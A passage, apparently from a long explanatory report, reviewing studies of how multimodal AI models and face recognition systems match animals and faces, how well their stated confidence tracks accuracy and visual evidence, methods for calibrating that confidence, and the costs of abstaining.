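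On random pairs, the best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, reached a d′ of 0.70 and an accuracy of 64%. Larger models did not always do better. Qwen2.5-VL-3B came third, well ahead of InternVL3-38B. The rank correlation between skill at naming species and skill at matching was .43, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Rayeed and colleagues conclude that a model's naming ability does not predict its matching ability, but 18 models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

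On hard pairs, 17 of the 18 models had a negative d′, between −0.93 and −0.09, meaning they answered "same" more often for two different animals than for one animal photographed twice. The exception, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna, gave one answer to every pair. Guessing would have produced a d′ near zero, so the other models were responding to something in the images. They probably judged by overall resemblance, and the researchers had chosen hard pairs for which resemblance suggested the wrong answer. InternVL3-8B's d′, for example, fell from 0.68 on random pairs to −0.74 on hard ones.

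MegaDescriptor, a program built for this job, failed in the same way. It reduces each photograph to numbers and accepts a match when the two sets of numbers are similar enough. On the zebras, it was right for 90% of easy pairs, 68% of random pairs and 32% of hard pairs. It has no language model, so the failure cannot come only from how chatbots handle words. The researchers did not test people, so the study does not show how many of the hard pairs a zebra expert would get right.

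Few users will encounter a set of pairs as difficult as the hard set, but the half made up of lookalikes is realistic. Police face searches return similar lookalikes whenever the right person is missing from the gallery.

### Answering "same" more often on harder pairs

The published values of d′ and c make it possible to estimate how often a model answered "same":

rate for same-animal pairs = Φ(d′/2 − c)

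rate for different-animal pairs = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The table shows the results of these formulas for the two Qwen models.

| Model and pairs | d′ | c | "Same" for the same animal | "Same" for different animals | "Same" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, easy | 2.29 | −0.88 | 98% | 40% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, random | 0.66 | −1.32 | 95% | 84% | 53% |
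| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, hard | −0.76 | −1.53 | 87% | 97% | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, easy | 1.28 | +0.13 | 70% | 22% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, random | 0.52 | +0.15 | 54% | 34% | 61% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, hard | −0.25 | −0.06 | 47% | 57% | 45% |

Seventeen of the 18 models leaned toward answering "same", nearly always more strongly on hard pairs than on easy ones. Rayeed and colleagues argue that a model that tracked its own uncertainty would have become more cautious on the hard pairs instead. By contrast, researchers have found that forensic examiners, who compare faces for a living, favor neither answer and moderate their confidence.

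The shift could occur even if the models kept the same standard. Because c measures the criterion's distance from the midpoint between same-individual and different-individual pairs, it becomes more negative under a fixed standard if the hard pairs look more alike overall than the easy ones. The models may therefore have failed to become stricter when they needed to, which is a smaller fault than becoming more lenient. The researchers also used only one wording of the question, which they acknowledge may have encouraged "yes" answers.

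Users have more reason to care whether the models would have reported lower confidence on the hard pairs. Bio-VQA could not measure this because its prompt gave the models no way to express doubt, and all 270,000 replies were a plain yes or no.

### ChatGPT on a test made for people

People also make many mistakes when they match unfamiliar faces. The average person gets 60% to 90% right on many such tests, according to *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026). The short version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard measure, has 40 pairs of photographs, 20 of the same person and 20 of two people who look similar. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* explains that the photographs were taken minutes apart with different cameras. The short gap makes the test easier than checking a traveller against a passport photograph that is several years old.

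Robin Kramer, a psychologist at the University of Lincoln, gave this test to ChatGPT in 2024. Kramer reported, in an article that Stuff republished, that ChatGPT scored 92.5% (37 of 40 pairs) and people averaged 81.3% (between 32 and 33 pairs). A 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT's score runs from about 80% to 97%, so the test is too short to show precisely how large the advantage was. The photographs may also have been in ChatGPT's training data, and OpenAI has since replaced the model.

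The score doesn't show whether ChatGPT made false matches or missed genuine ones, which would matter to a border force. If all three of its mistakes were false matches, it leaned toward answering "same", with a c of about −0.5. If all three were missed matches, c was about +0.5.

In *Fusing ChatGPT and human decisions in unfamiliar face matching*, Kramer (2025) then tested whether ChatGPT's answers could improve people's decisions. One way to combine two judgements is to average their confidence, counting "same" as positive and "different" as negative. If one judge says "same" with a confidence of 90 and the other says "different" with a confidence of 60, the average is +15, a weak "same". Kramer reports that combining a person's response with ChatGPT's gave better results than using the person's response alone or combining two people's responses. This held in one experiment where people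 used a rating scale and in another where they gave a decision and then their confidence.

A person paired with a more accurate partner should improve, so the stricter test is whether the pair outperforms ChatGPT alone. Other research on face recognition suggests that teams gain most when both members are about equally accurate. When people had the final say over a highly accurate face recognition system, the team did worse than the system alone, because people often overruled its correct decisions and missed its errors.

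### Rating a pair of faces from 0 to 100

Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, showed nine open models pairs of faces and asked how likely the faces were to belong to the same person, on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. The models were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and only FaceLLM-8B had special training on faces. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B gave only two different numbers, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

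The models were measured by equal error rate, which is the error rate when the score needed for a match is set so that the model accepts mismatched pairs as often as it rejects genuine ones. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Equal error rate on IJB-C | Equal error rate on RFW |
|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 5.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.4% | 35.0% |
| Idefics3-8B | 11.2% | 35.1% |

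Öztürk and colleagues attribute the gap between the two collections to the number of photographs. IJB-C has an average of about 20 pictures or video frames on each side of a comparison, and RFW has fewer than four. The model scored each picture from one side against every picture from the other, and the researchers averaged the scores. With 20 pictures on each side, this takes 400 questions. A user who uploads two photographs and asks once should therefore expect results closer to those for RFW in the right-hand column, if not worse.

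The models' scores also tended to be too coarse for strict security. A system that may accept only one in 1,000 mismatched pairs needs a threshold score that no more than one in 1,000 of them reach. If a model gives its top score to 1% of mismatched pairs, no threshold can reduce false matches below 1% without rejecting every pair. Only four models gave scores varied enough to set a one-in-1,000 threshold on IJB-C.

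The study mainly aimed to compare demographic groups. On IJB-C, the equal error rate was highest for white people in five of the eight remaining models. This is unusual, since conventional face recognition systems have often done worst on people with darker skin. Differences between ethnic groups were larger on RFW. The group with the worst results depended on both the model and the dataset, so no single correction for bias would suit all of these models.

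Fairness rankings also depend on the measure used. FaceLLM-8B had the smallest gap on IJB-C between the groups with the highest and lowest false match rates, at 2 percentage points. But it looked less fair than Qwen2-VL-2B by the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the overall level, even though Qwen2-VL-2B was wrong about a third of the time for every group. Sample sizes limit the comparison at strict thresholds. The IJB-C sample had between 670 and 800 comparisons for each of the African, East Asian and South Asian groups, so a false match rate of one in 1,000 would mean less than one mistake per group.

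Two larger closed models struggled with harder pictures. Sony, Jain and Ross (2026), in *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 10,000 pairs of faces, many seen from extreme angles, and let them answer "match", "non-match" or "uncertain". They also tried adding the scores and verdicts of conventional face recognition programs to the prompt. Even with this help, GPT-4o matched only 75.1% of genuine pairs and called many of the rest uncertain, though it rejected 98.6% of mismatched pairs. Gemini matched 95.9% of genuine pairs but also accepted 6.1% of mismatched ones. A commercial face recognition system alone matched 99.69% of genuine pairs and accepted no mismatched ones.

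### From a similarity score to a probability

A face recognition program scores the similarity of two pictures on its own scale, so a score of 0.80 does not mean an 80% chance that they show the same person. Another program might give the same pair 0.55 and be just as accurate, because its decisions depend only on the order of its scores and the choice of threshold.

Öztürk and colleagues asked their models for a likelihood but used the replies as similarity scores. An equal error rate, like the AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show whether 80% of the pairs rated 80 show the same individual.

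To turn a score into a probability, one first needs the likelihood ratio. This compares how often the score occurs among genuine pairs with how often it occurs among mismatched ones:

likelihood ratio = share of genuine pairs with this score / share of mismatched pairs with this score

Estimating it takes a large set of pairs whose true answers are known. The second ingredient is the base rate, expressed as odds. Bayes's theorem then combines the two:

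odds that the pair is genuine = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

FaceLLM-8B, for example, accepted 98.0% of genuine pairs on IJB-C when its threshold was set to accept 10% of mismatched ones. An acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of 98/10, or 9.8. If half of all pairs are genuine, the odds that an accepted pair is genuine are 9.8 to 1, a probability of 91%. If only one pair in 100 is genuine, as when someone compares a photograph with 100 people, one of whom is the right person, the odds are 9.8 to 99 and the probability drops to 9%. These calculations treat all accepted pairs alike, but a pair that barely passes the threshold is less likely to be genuine than one with a very high score. Converting a score into a probability therefore requires a likelihood ratio for that score.

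Sony and colleagues made unusual use of likelihood ratios, to measure how strongly the wording of a model's explanation pointed to a match. They converted each ratio Λ into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula Λ/(1 + Λ). This score equals the probability of a match when half of all pairs show the same individual. At any other base rate, it would need adjusting to be read as a probability.

A likelihood ratio is only valid for pairs like those used to estimate it. If mismatched pairs from one ethnic group tend to score higher than those from another, a score of 90 is weaker evidence of a match in the first group, and using the same conversion from score to likelihood ratio for everyone will overstate that evidence. The ratio also depends on how the pairs were chosen. In Bio-VQA's easy set, a "same" answer from Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. In the hard set, the ratio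 was about 0.9, so a "same" answer was slight evidence that the animals were different.

### FaceNet and human witnesses on the same lineups

In 2024, researchers tested FaceNet, an open-source face recognition program from Google, and 237 human witnesses on the same lineups. The participants, some recruited at Georgia State University, watched six videos of real robberies, break-ins and purse snatchings, three clear and three unclear. After each video, they did another task for about 75 seconds and then saw six photographs. They could pick someone or say that the culprit was not there, and they rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In lineups without the culprit, the innocent suspect was someone other raters had judged similar to the culprit.

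FaceNet compared the culprit's face in each video frame with the six photographs. The researchers counted the closest face as FaceNet's choice. One face is always closest, so the result was never "none of these".

| | Picked the culprit when present | Picked the innocent suspect when the culprit was absent | Suspect picks that are right, with equal numbers of each lineup |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, clear video | 43% | 11% | 80% |
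| FaceNet, unclear video | 39% | 15% | 72% |
| People, clear video | 34% | 15% | 69% |
| People, unclear video | 24% | 28% | 46% |

FaceNet was significantly better than people at separating guilty from innocent suspects, with both clear and unclear videos. It had a large advantage because it could compare the video directly with the photographs, while people had to rely on memory. But it did not do better in every case, and it performed poorly on the videos with Hispanic culprits.

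The researchers also drew confidence-accuracy curves for people and for FaceNet, using similarity in place of confidence for FaceNet. People's picks of the suspect were generally more accurate at higher confidence, and FaceNet's accuracy rose with similarity in much the same way. When FaceNet's similarity was in the highest band, every suspect it picked was the culprit.

This method directly tests how informative a similarity score is, but the perfect result comes from only six videos. Frames from one video show the same face in similar conditions, so having many frames adds less evidence than it seems to. The researchers want replications with other systems before police rely on the finding. A lineup also contains only six faces, whereas a search of millions of photographs can turn up a much closer lookalike.

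The same method would work for a multimodal model, using its stated confidence instead of similarity. No published study appears to have given such a model lineups that sometimes leave out the person sought and asked how confident it was in its answer. The lookalike experiment by Argueta and colleagues has a similar design, but only people rated their confidence.

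## Whether a model's confidence reflects the visual evidence

Signal detection theory explains why confident witnesses tend to be right: their choice and their confidence come from the same impression. It is tempting to extend this reasoning to a model that names a bird and adds "95%". Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Confidence is informative about accuracy when it draws on the same evidence as the choice.
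2. Someone has to record it before outside influence can change it.
3. A model's stated confidence meets both conditions.
4. Therefore, a model's stated confidence is informative about accuracy.

Lineup research supports the first two premises for people, and the second is one reason for the pristine conditions. The third is an assumption about models that experiments can test. If it is false, the conclusion could still be true for another reason. A model might learn in training to state high confidence for dogs, which it usually identifies correctly, and low confidence for moths, which it usually gets wrong. Its confidence would then help separate right answers from wrong ones in a mixed set of pictures, but would be the same for a sharp photograph of a moth and one too blurred to identify.

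Even if the third premise is true, it supports only discrimination. A model could base its answer and its confidence on the same evidence and still be badly overconfident, like the border officer faced with blurry photographs.

### Rewriting the model's notes

Many models describe the image and reason in writing before they answer. If their confidence depends on this text, changing the text should change the confidence. Yang, Han and colleagues tested this in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (September 2026), using small open models from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family. They also tested versions of these models that Xiao, Xu and Gan (*VL-Calibration*, 2026) had trained to state their confidence more accurately. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

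The main experiment had four steps:

1. The model wrote a description of the picture, a chain of reasoning and an answer.
2. A second model wrote five alternatives to one of these parts. The new descriptions still had to fit the picture, and the new reasoning had to reach the same answer by another route. For the answer, the researchers substituted other candidates.
3. They put each alternative in place of the original, left the other parts alone, and read off the probability that the first model gave to each confidence score.
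4. They compared these probabilities between alternatives, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. They counted anything up to 0.1 as nearly unchanged.

The table shows how often confidence was nearly unchanged, on four sets of mathematical problems with pictures.

| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | Same model after VL-Calibration |
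|---|---|---|
| Description of the picture | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because all the descriptions were meant to be true, so there was little reason for a model's confidence to change. The result in the last row is harder to justify because two different answers cannot both be right, although equally low confidence would be appropriate if both were wrong.

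The measure also ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose a model gives a 9 with 90% probability and a 2 with 10% probability, and a change in its notes shifts those probabilities to 60% and 40%. Its expected score falls from 8.3 to 6.2, but the measure still counts the pair as nearly unchanged. If all the probability moved from 8 to 9, the measure would count that as the largest possible change.

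Yang and colleagues also tested the models on notes that contained errors. A larger model wrote a correct description and correct reasoning for about 18,000 problems. The researchers then introduced one error at a time: a false detail in the description, such as a wrong count or colour, a slip in the reasoning, or a wrong answer. On average across the three kinds of error, confidence fell by 6 points out of 100 for Qwen3-VL-4B and by 8 points for the 8B model. After VL-Calibration, it fell by 5 and 7 points. Confidence fell least when the error was in the description.

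These small drops in confidence are hard to interpret for the ordinary Qwen models. The researchers falsified the description or the reasoning but left the correct answer in place and the picture in view, so high confidence in the answer was still reasonable. The result counts more heavily against VL-Calibration, which gives a separate confidence for what it has seen. That confidence should be lower when the description contains a false count. Some of the errors were also hard to spot. Another model identified the flawed version in a sample of the pairs only 72% to 76% of the time.

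In a third experiment, the researchers hid some or all of the notes from the model when it stated its confidence, but left the picture and the answer available. Confidence fell modestly as they hid a quarter, half and three-quarters of the words, but rose again when they hid them all. Qwen3-VL-4B was still about 4 points more confident with all its notes than with none. The version trained with VL-Calibration was about 1 point less confident with all its notes, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

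Witnesses who choose slowly are more often wrong, so a model's confidence might also be expected to fall when it hesitates. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" appeared in 22.5% of Qwen3-VL-4B's solutions and in 57.2% of those from the VL-Calibration version. The researchers cut each solution off just before such a phrase and again at the end of the sentence that followed, kept the final answer the same, and measured confidence at both points. Confidence changed by no more than 2 points out of 100 in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL-4B and 49.0% for the VL-Calibration version, with no general tendency to fall. In one example, Qwen3-VL-4B hesitated six times, reached a wrong answer and gave its confidence as 9 out of 10. Confidence should not always fall, because a second look may confirm the first. The test would be more informative if it separated the hesitations that led to wrong answers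 from those that led to right ones.

The experiments show that a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to the source of its confidence. When a response describes a mushroom's white gills and the ring on its stem, then gives "90% sure", those features may have had little to do with the 90%. But the model had the picture throughout the experiments, so its confidence may have come directly from the picture rather than from the text. Testing whether confidence depends on the picture requires changing the picture and checking whether the confidence changes.

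### Changing the picture

In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred only the part of the picture that a question was about. For "Is there a spoon in the image?", one program picked out the word "spoon", a second located the region most likely to contain one, and a third traced its outline. Zhang then blurred that region and compared the model's token probabilities before and after. If they hardly changed, Zhang called the model insensitive on that question.

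Across six open models and three sets of questions, the share of insensitive answers ranged from 40% to 97%. Blurring the whole picture had a much larger effect. In a sample of 200 questions put to Qwen3-VL-8B, only 6% of the answers were insensitive to the blurring.

Zhang concludes that information about the local blur reaches the models' vision encoders but often is not used beyond them. Zhang took 83 pictures on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to the blur and trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's encoder. The classifier correctly distinguished blurred pictures from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, while the models' preferred answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the pictures.

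The experiment does not establish this, though it may be true. A blurred spoon can still be recognisable, and the table around it makes a spoon likely, so a person would notice the blur and still give the same answer. Insensitivity to the blur is a fault only when the blur has removed what the answer depended on, and the way to check that is to measure accuracy. The accuracy results were mixed. On one set of questions, about whether objects were present, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% wrong in the fifth of questions where it was least sensitive and none wrong in the fifth where it was most sensitive. On another set, which tested basic visual features, it got 15% wrong in the least sensitive fifth and 25% wrong in the most sensitive fifth.

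Zhang's results for stated confidence are more directly relevant. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer about whether an object was present. The AUROC of these ratings was typically between 0.55 and 0.65, only slightly better than chance. For the same questions, the AUROC of token probability ranged from 0.54 to 0.85, depending on the model. Stated confidence was also almost unrelated to how much the blur affected the answer (correlations between −0.08 and +0.05), so models were about as confident when their answers depended on the object in question as when they did not. The exact figures depend on how the request is worded. Zhang tried a second wording on one model, and it changed the AUROC by up to 0.06.

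Two other experiments removed enough of the picture to make the questions harder or impossible. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to the part of the picture that held the key information. Accuracy dropped sharply while confidence stayed nearly flat. They calculated confidence as an average from token probabilities, so the problem is not limited to the confidence figures that models state in words.

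When Xiao and colleagues removed the pictures from a set of mathematical problems that need them, Qwen3-VL-4B's average stated confidence fell from 93% to 70%. The drop shows that the model's confidence depends partly on the picture, but 70% is far too high for a question about a missing diagram. The third premise is therefore partly true of this model.

### Failing to see and failing to know

Suppose a model is asked where an insect comes from and gives an answer with 40% confidence. The photograph may be too dark, the model may never have learned to recognise the insect, or it may recognise the insect but lack information about its range. A better photograph would help only in the first case. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, July 2026) presents a series of checks to distinguish these failures in four open models.

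The researchers first discarded any question that one of the models could answer from a blank white image. For each remaining question, they tested recognition by asking, for example, "Is the plant in the image a foxglove?", then repeated the question with three wrong names. A model passed only if it said yes to the right name and no to the other three. Random guessing would pass about 6% of the time. If a model passed but had got the original question wrong, the researchers asked that question again with the name included, so that the model no longer had to recognise anything.

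| Result across the four models | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 6–26% | 9–23% |
| Recognised it, and answered correctly only when given the name | 13–21% | 14–21% |
| Recognised it, but failed even when given the name | 51–64% | 37–38% |

On these figures, most failures come from missing knowledge. That seems to conflict with Video SimpleQA, where recognition was usually the hardest step. But the recognition check here was much easier than free naming, because the wrong names came at random from the same broad group, such as one mammal for another. A model could pass by telling a moth from a beetle, even if it could not tell that moth from a similar one. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have recognised the subject too vaguely to answer the question. Some of the failures in the bottom row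 may therefore come from poor recognition.

The researchers created clear cases of failing to see by taking pictures that a model recognised and making them steadily worse with blur, noise, compression and lower resolution. They kept the first version of each picture that the model failed to recognise. The model still recognised some pictures at the heaviest damage, and the researchers did not count those as failures. They then tested whether anything in the model distinguished subjects it could no longer recognise because of the damage from subjects it had never recognised.

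A classifier trained on the model's internal state just after it had processed the picture did this almost perfectly, scoring 97 where random guessing scored 31. The probability of the model's answer scored 33. That probability was also useless for predicting which questions a model would get right after it had recognised the subject, scoring 30 where guessing scored just under 30. A classifier that used the model's internal state at the end of the question scored 63 on the same task.

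These comparisons did not include stated confidence, which could have done better or worse than the answer's probability. The score of 97 also comes from artificially damaged images. A classifier can learn to detect traces of noise and compression without learning whether the subject is still recognisable, so it might do much worse on photographs with ordinary problems, such as a bird half hidden by leaves. Even so, the models contained information about the cause of a failure that the probabilities of their answers did not convey. That information could help a user decide whether to take another photograph or consult a field guide, which a single percentage cannot do even if it is well calibrated.

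### Influence before and after the answer

The second condition, that nobody should influence the confidence before it is recorded, should be easy to meet when a user starts a new conversation and asks for the answer and the confidence in one message. In real conversations, users often influence the model first. Grok's reply about the injured man at Bondi Beach began with "Yes", which suggests that a user had already proposed the name. Such a reply resembles an identification by a witness who has been shown one photograph and told whom the police suspect.

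In their answer-swapping experiment, Yang and colleagues inserted answers that the model had not given, and its confidence often stayed much the same. This gives some reason to worry that a model may also rate a name suggested by a user much like its own answer. The experiment did not test user suggestions, however, and a question like "Isn't this a chanterelle?" could affect the answer, the confidence, both or neither.

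Wells and Bradfield tested how praise affects witnesses' confidence, but none of these picture experiments tested this in models. The closest result is from Wang and Rambow's grid task, where GPT-5.4's confidence rose, but that finding rests on only six cases in which the model changed its answer, all after new information rather than praise. These experiments therefore don't show whether praise inflates a model's confidence in an identification, and the result from human witnesses may not apply to models.

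Reinforcement learning also gives models a kind of feedback that has no counterpart in a police lineup. During training, a model produces many answers and receives a numerical reward for each, which makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026) point out in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* that a reward for correct answers alone does not penalise a confident mistake more than a hesitant one. Such training can make a model more accurate without rewarding it for expressing doubt.

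A user can remove the influence of earlier messages by opening a new conversation and asking about the picture without suggesting a name. Nobody can similarly undo the effect of an officer saying "good" to a witness. Training influences every conversation, and only the developer can remove that influence, by changing what training rewards.

### Combining token probability with stated confidence

Dang and colleagues tried to get more out of the confidence figures that existing models already provide. For each multiple-choice answer, they calculated five quantities: the token probability, the stated confidence, how closely these two agree, the gap in token probability between the two leading options, and how concentrated the probability is on a few options. They then combined the five:

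estimated chance of being right = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₅x₅))

Here x₁ to x₅ are the five quantities, the first three on a log-odds scale, and w₁ to w₅ are their weights. The researchers chose the weights that best predicted which answers were right in a set they had already marked. They did not allow negative weights, so stronger support from any of the five could not lower the estimate. They then adjusted b until the average estimate matched the model's overall accuracy.

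The table gives some of the results. MMStar and MMMU-Pro are hard sets of picture questions, and MMBench is an easier one. ECE is in percentage points. Where the table gives only one AUROC, it is the higher of the values for token probability and stated confidence.

| Model and test | ECE, token | ECE, stated | ECE, combined | AUROC, better single figure | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
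| GPT-4o, MMBench | 7.6 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o, MMStar | 28.4 | 21.7 | 7.7 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMMU-Pro | 35.5 | 47.7 | 10.6 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MMMU-Pro | 51.4 | 41.9 | 2.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6, MMMU-Pro | 26.5 | 37.2 | 8.5 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

Calibration improved greatly, but discrimination stayed the same or got worse. InternVL3.5-8B's ECE fell almost to zero, yet its combined figure separated right answers from wrong ones much less well than its stated confidence did. The model's token probability had an AUROC of 0.50 on that test, no better than chance, so adding it to stated confidence probably weakened a useful measure. On MMBench, by contrast, token probability discriminated better than stated confidence for all seven models.

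The gain in ECE is also partly due to an uneven comparison, because only the combined figure was adjusted to marked answers. Adjusting either of the single figures to the same answers would probably have removed much of the error too.

Someone who can mark a few hundred answers can easily use this method to get percentages that are right on average. But it does not make a model's confidence depend more on the picture. If neither original figure reflects that the bird is mostly hidden, the combined figure won't either.

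### Separate confidence in seeing and in reasoning

VL-Calibration changes the model itself. It trains the model to describe the picture, reason about it, answer, and then give two confidence scores, one for what it saw (v) and one for its reasoning (r). The overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

overall confidence = 2 × v × r / (v + r)

A model that is 30% sure of what it saw and 90% sure of its reasoning has an overall confidence of 45%, whereas an ordinary average would be 60%. The lower figure is sensible because a model that misreads a picture rarely reaches the right answer, even if it reasons well.

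Training the model's visual confidence score requires some measure of whether it described the picture correctly. Nobody had labelled the descriptions as right or wrong, so Xiao and colleagues estimated this from the model's own behaviour. They hid 80% of the picture and measured how much the probabilities of the words in the description changed. A large change suggests that the description depended on the picture. They also measured how uncertain the model was about which words to use. The estimate is high when the change is large and the uncertainty is low. Training rewarded right answers and reduced the reward when the model's overall confidence was far from the outcome or its visual confidence was far from this estimate.

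The estimate can be high even when the model is wrong. A model that relies heavily on a photo of a poisonous mushroom but confidently identifies it as an edible one would score well on both counts. Xiao and colleagues compared the estimate with Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts on 1,500 descriptions and found an AUROC of 0.75, which makes it useful but far from a substitute for marking the descriptions.

The researchers trained on 12,000 problems and averaged the results over 13 tests, most of them mathematical.

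| | Accuracy | ECE, in points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B before training | 51.6% | 42.1 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after training | 72.7% | 9.8 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 61.0% | 40.1 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training | 76.1% | 7.1 | 0.76 |

Much of the fall in ECE comes from the 4B model's higher accuracy, which rose by 21 points with training. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence also fell by 11 points, from about 94% to 83%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by 32 points. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the confidence itself improved.

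When the researchers split the confidence into two scores but trained only on whether the final answer was right, the results were nearly the same as with a single score. Results improved when they added the estimate of how well the model had seen. When they removed the pictures, the trained model's average confidence fell from 83% to 22%. Before training, it fell from 93% to 70%. With a rival method that trained a single score, it fell from 94% to 53%.

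In September, Yang and colleagues objected that VL-Calibration made confidence depend even less on the model's written work than before. Their results are compatible with those from the missing pictures, since the trained model may judge its chances from the picture and the question and largely ignore its own description. That would be acceptable for a user who wants to know whether to believe the name of a bird. But the method presents the score for seeing as a check on the description, which would then be unjustified.

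The same critics also tested the trained models on two sets of picture questions outside the ten benchmarks in their main comparison, and these results matter more for visual identification. On GQA, a set of questions about real-world pictures, the 4B model's ECE rose from 20.0 to 22.3 points and its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.61. The 8B model's ECE fell from 33.8 to 24.6 points, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.61 to 0.60. Results on the other set, MM-Vet, were similarly mixed. Neither set showed the large gain in discrimination found on mathematical problems, so a model that has learned to predict its errors in geometry may not be able to predict when it will mistake one bird for another.

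### Training on damaged pictures

Two other methods directly train a model to be less confident when the picture is worse. Du and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B pairs of pictures, one clean and one with noise over the important parts. They rewarded the model more the further its confidence fell on the noisy picture. They also rewarded confidence in right answers and penalized confidence in wrong ones.

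The training made confidence more sensitive to the picture. On a set of mathematical problems, noise lowered confidence about four times as much as before, and hidden objects and changed viewpoints also had larger effects. Calibration hardly improved. On clean pictures, ECE fell from 64.6 to 62.2 points and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.59. On noisy pictures, AUROC stayed at 0.60. Confidence can therefore respond to the visual evidence but still be far too high and fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. The method's much larger gains in accuracy came mostly from a later stage, in which the model answered each question several times and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped check and choose among the answers.

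Cui and colleagues trained stated confidence instead of token probability. Their penalty for each pair of pictures is

penalty = max(0, confidence on damaged picture − confidence on clean picture + required drop)

The required drop in confidence grows with the damage to the picture. If the required drop is 10 points, a model whose confidence falls from 80% to 60% receives no penalty, while one whose confidence falls from 80% to 78% receives a penalty of 8 points. A second penalty applies when the model answers the same question several times and is not at least 5 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Cui and colleagues report that the first penalty substantially reduced ECE and the Brier score and left accuracy about the same, while the second raised accuracy. They used the same eight kinds of damage in training and testing, so the improvement might not extend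 to other kinds.

Both methods train a model to be less confident when image quality is poor, but many misidentifications start from an excellent picture. A poisonous mushroom may look just like an edible species in a sharp photograph, and a face search may return a clear photograph of an innocent person. This training would not lower the model's confidence in such cases. It would be better to train on pairs of equally sharp photographs of lookalikes, where one shows the distinguishing feature and the other leaves it out.

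### Differences between a model and a witness

A model can answer the same question thousands of times in separate conversations, whereas police get only one good chance to test a witness's memory. Researchers can also test a model on thousands of pictures with known answers and measure how often it is right when it reports 90% confidence. No witness identifies enough culprits to be tested this way, so courts have to rely on averages over other people. However, a model's results apply only to that model, and companies replace their models often.

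Asking a model the same question again cannot expose a mistake it makes consistently, and asking a different model helps less than one might hope. Zhang found that models tended to be insensitive to blur on the same pictures, even when they had different vision encoders. On 11 questions, three models gave the same kind of confident wrong answer, such as denying that a plainly visible object was present. Blurring the relevant part of the picture made almost no difference to any of them.

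Because the picture remains available after the model names a bird, a user can cover the bird, open a new conversation and ask again. If the model gives the same name with the same confidence, neither can have depended much on the bird's appearance. The background is sometimes legitimate evidence, since a reed bed makes some species more likely than others, but it should not make a model 95% sure. A user can also zoom in on the wing or beak to check whether the name still seems right.

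A model relies least on memory when it compares two photographs because, like the border officer, it has everything it needs in front of it. But to name a warbler, it has to compare the picture with what it learned about warblers in training, and the photograph cannot show whether that knowledge is complete. Most of the chatbots that mistook Pope Leo XIV for an earlier pope had a clear view of a man at the Vatican, but looking again would not have supplied the name they lacked.

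## The cost of declining or answering vaguely

A chatbot that has never learned the new pope's name can still reply honestly to a photograph of Leo XIV. It can give a low-confidence answer, such as "possibly Pope Francis, but I'm only 30% sure", or a coarser answer, which is true but less specific, such as "a pope at the Vatican". It can also abstain, which means declining to identify him because it isn't sure enough. Each of these is better than a confident mistake, but each has a drawback. Users may forget the "30%" and remember the name. A coarser answer may leave out the detail they wanted. Abstaining withholds guesses that would have been right along with those that would have been wrong.

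A model that says "I don't identify people from their faces" is following a privacy policy rather than abstaining because it is unsure, and it may recognise the person with near certainty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) keeps such refusals separate from abstention because counting them together would distort any measure of what a model can do. A refusal policy would have stopped Grok from misnaming the injured man at Bondi Beach, but also from naming him correctly.

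This difference affected the scoring of WorldVQA, the naming test from January 2026. One in seven of its questions asks about a public figure, and several closed models refused so many of these that Zhou and colleagues left the category out of the overall scores. If they had kept it and Gemini 3 Pro had refused every question in it, the model's accuracy would have fallen from 47.4% to 40.6%, even though its ability to identify things was the same. Leaving the category out makes the comparison fairer, but WorldVQA then can't measure how well those models recognise people.

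### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs λ points (the Greek letter lambda), and abstaining earns 0. If p is the chance that the answer is right, then on average answering earns

expected score = p − λ × (1 − p)

This is more than 0 only when

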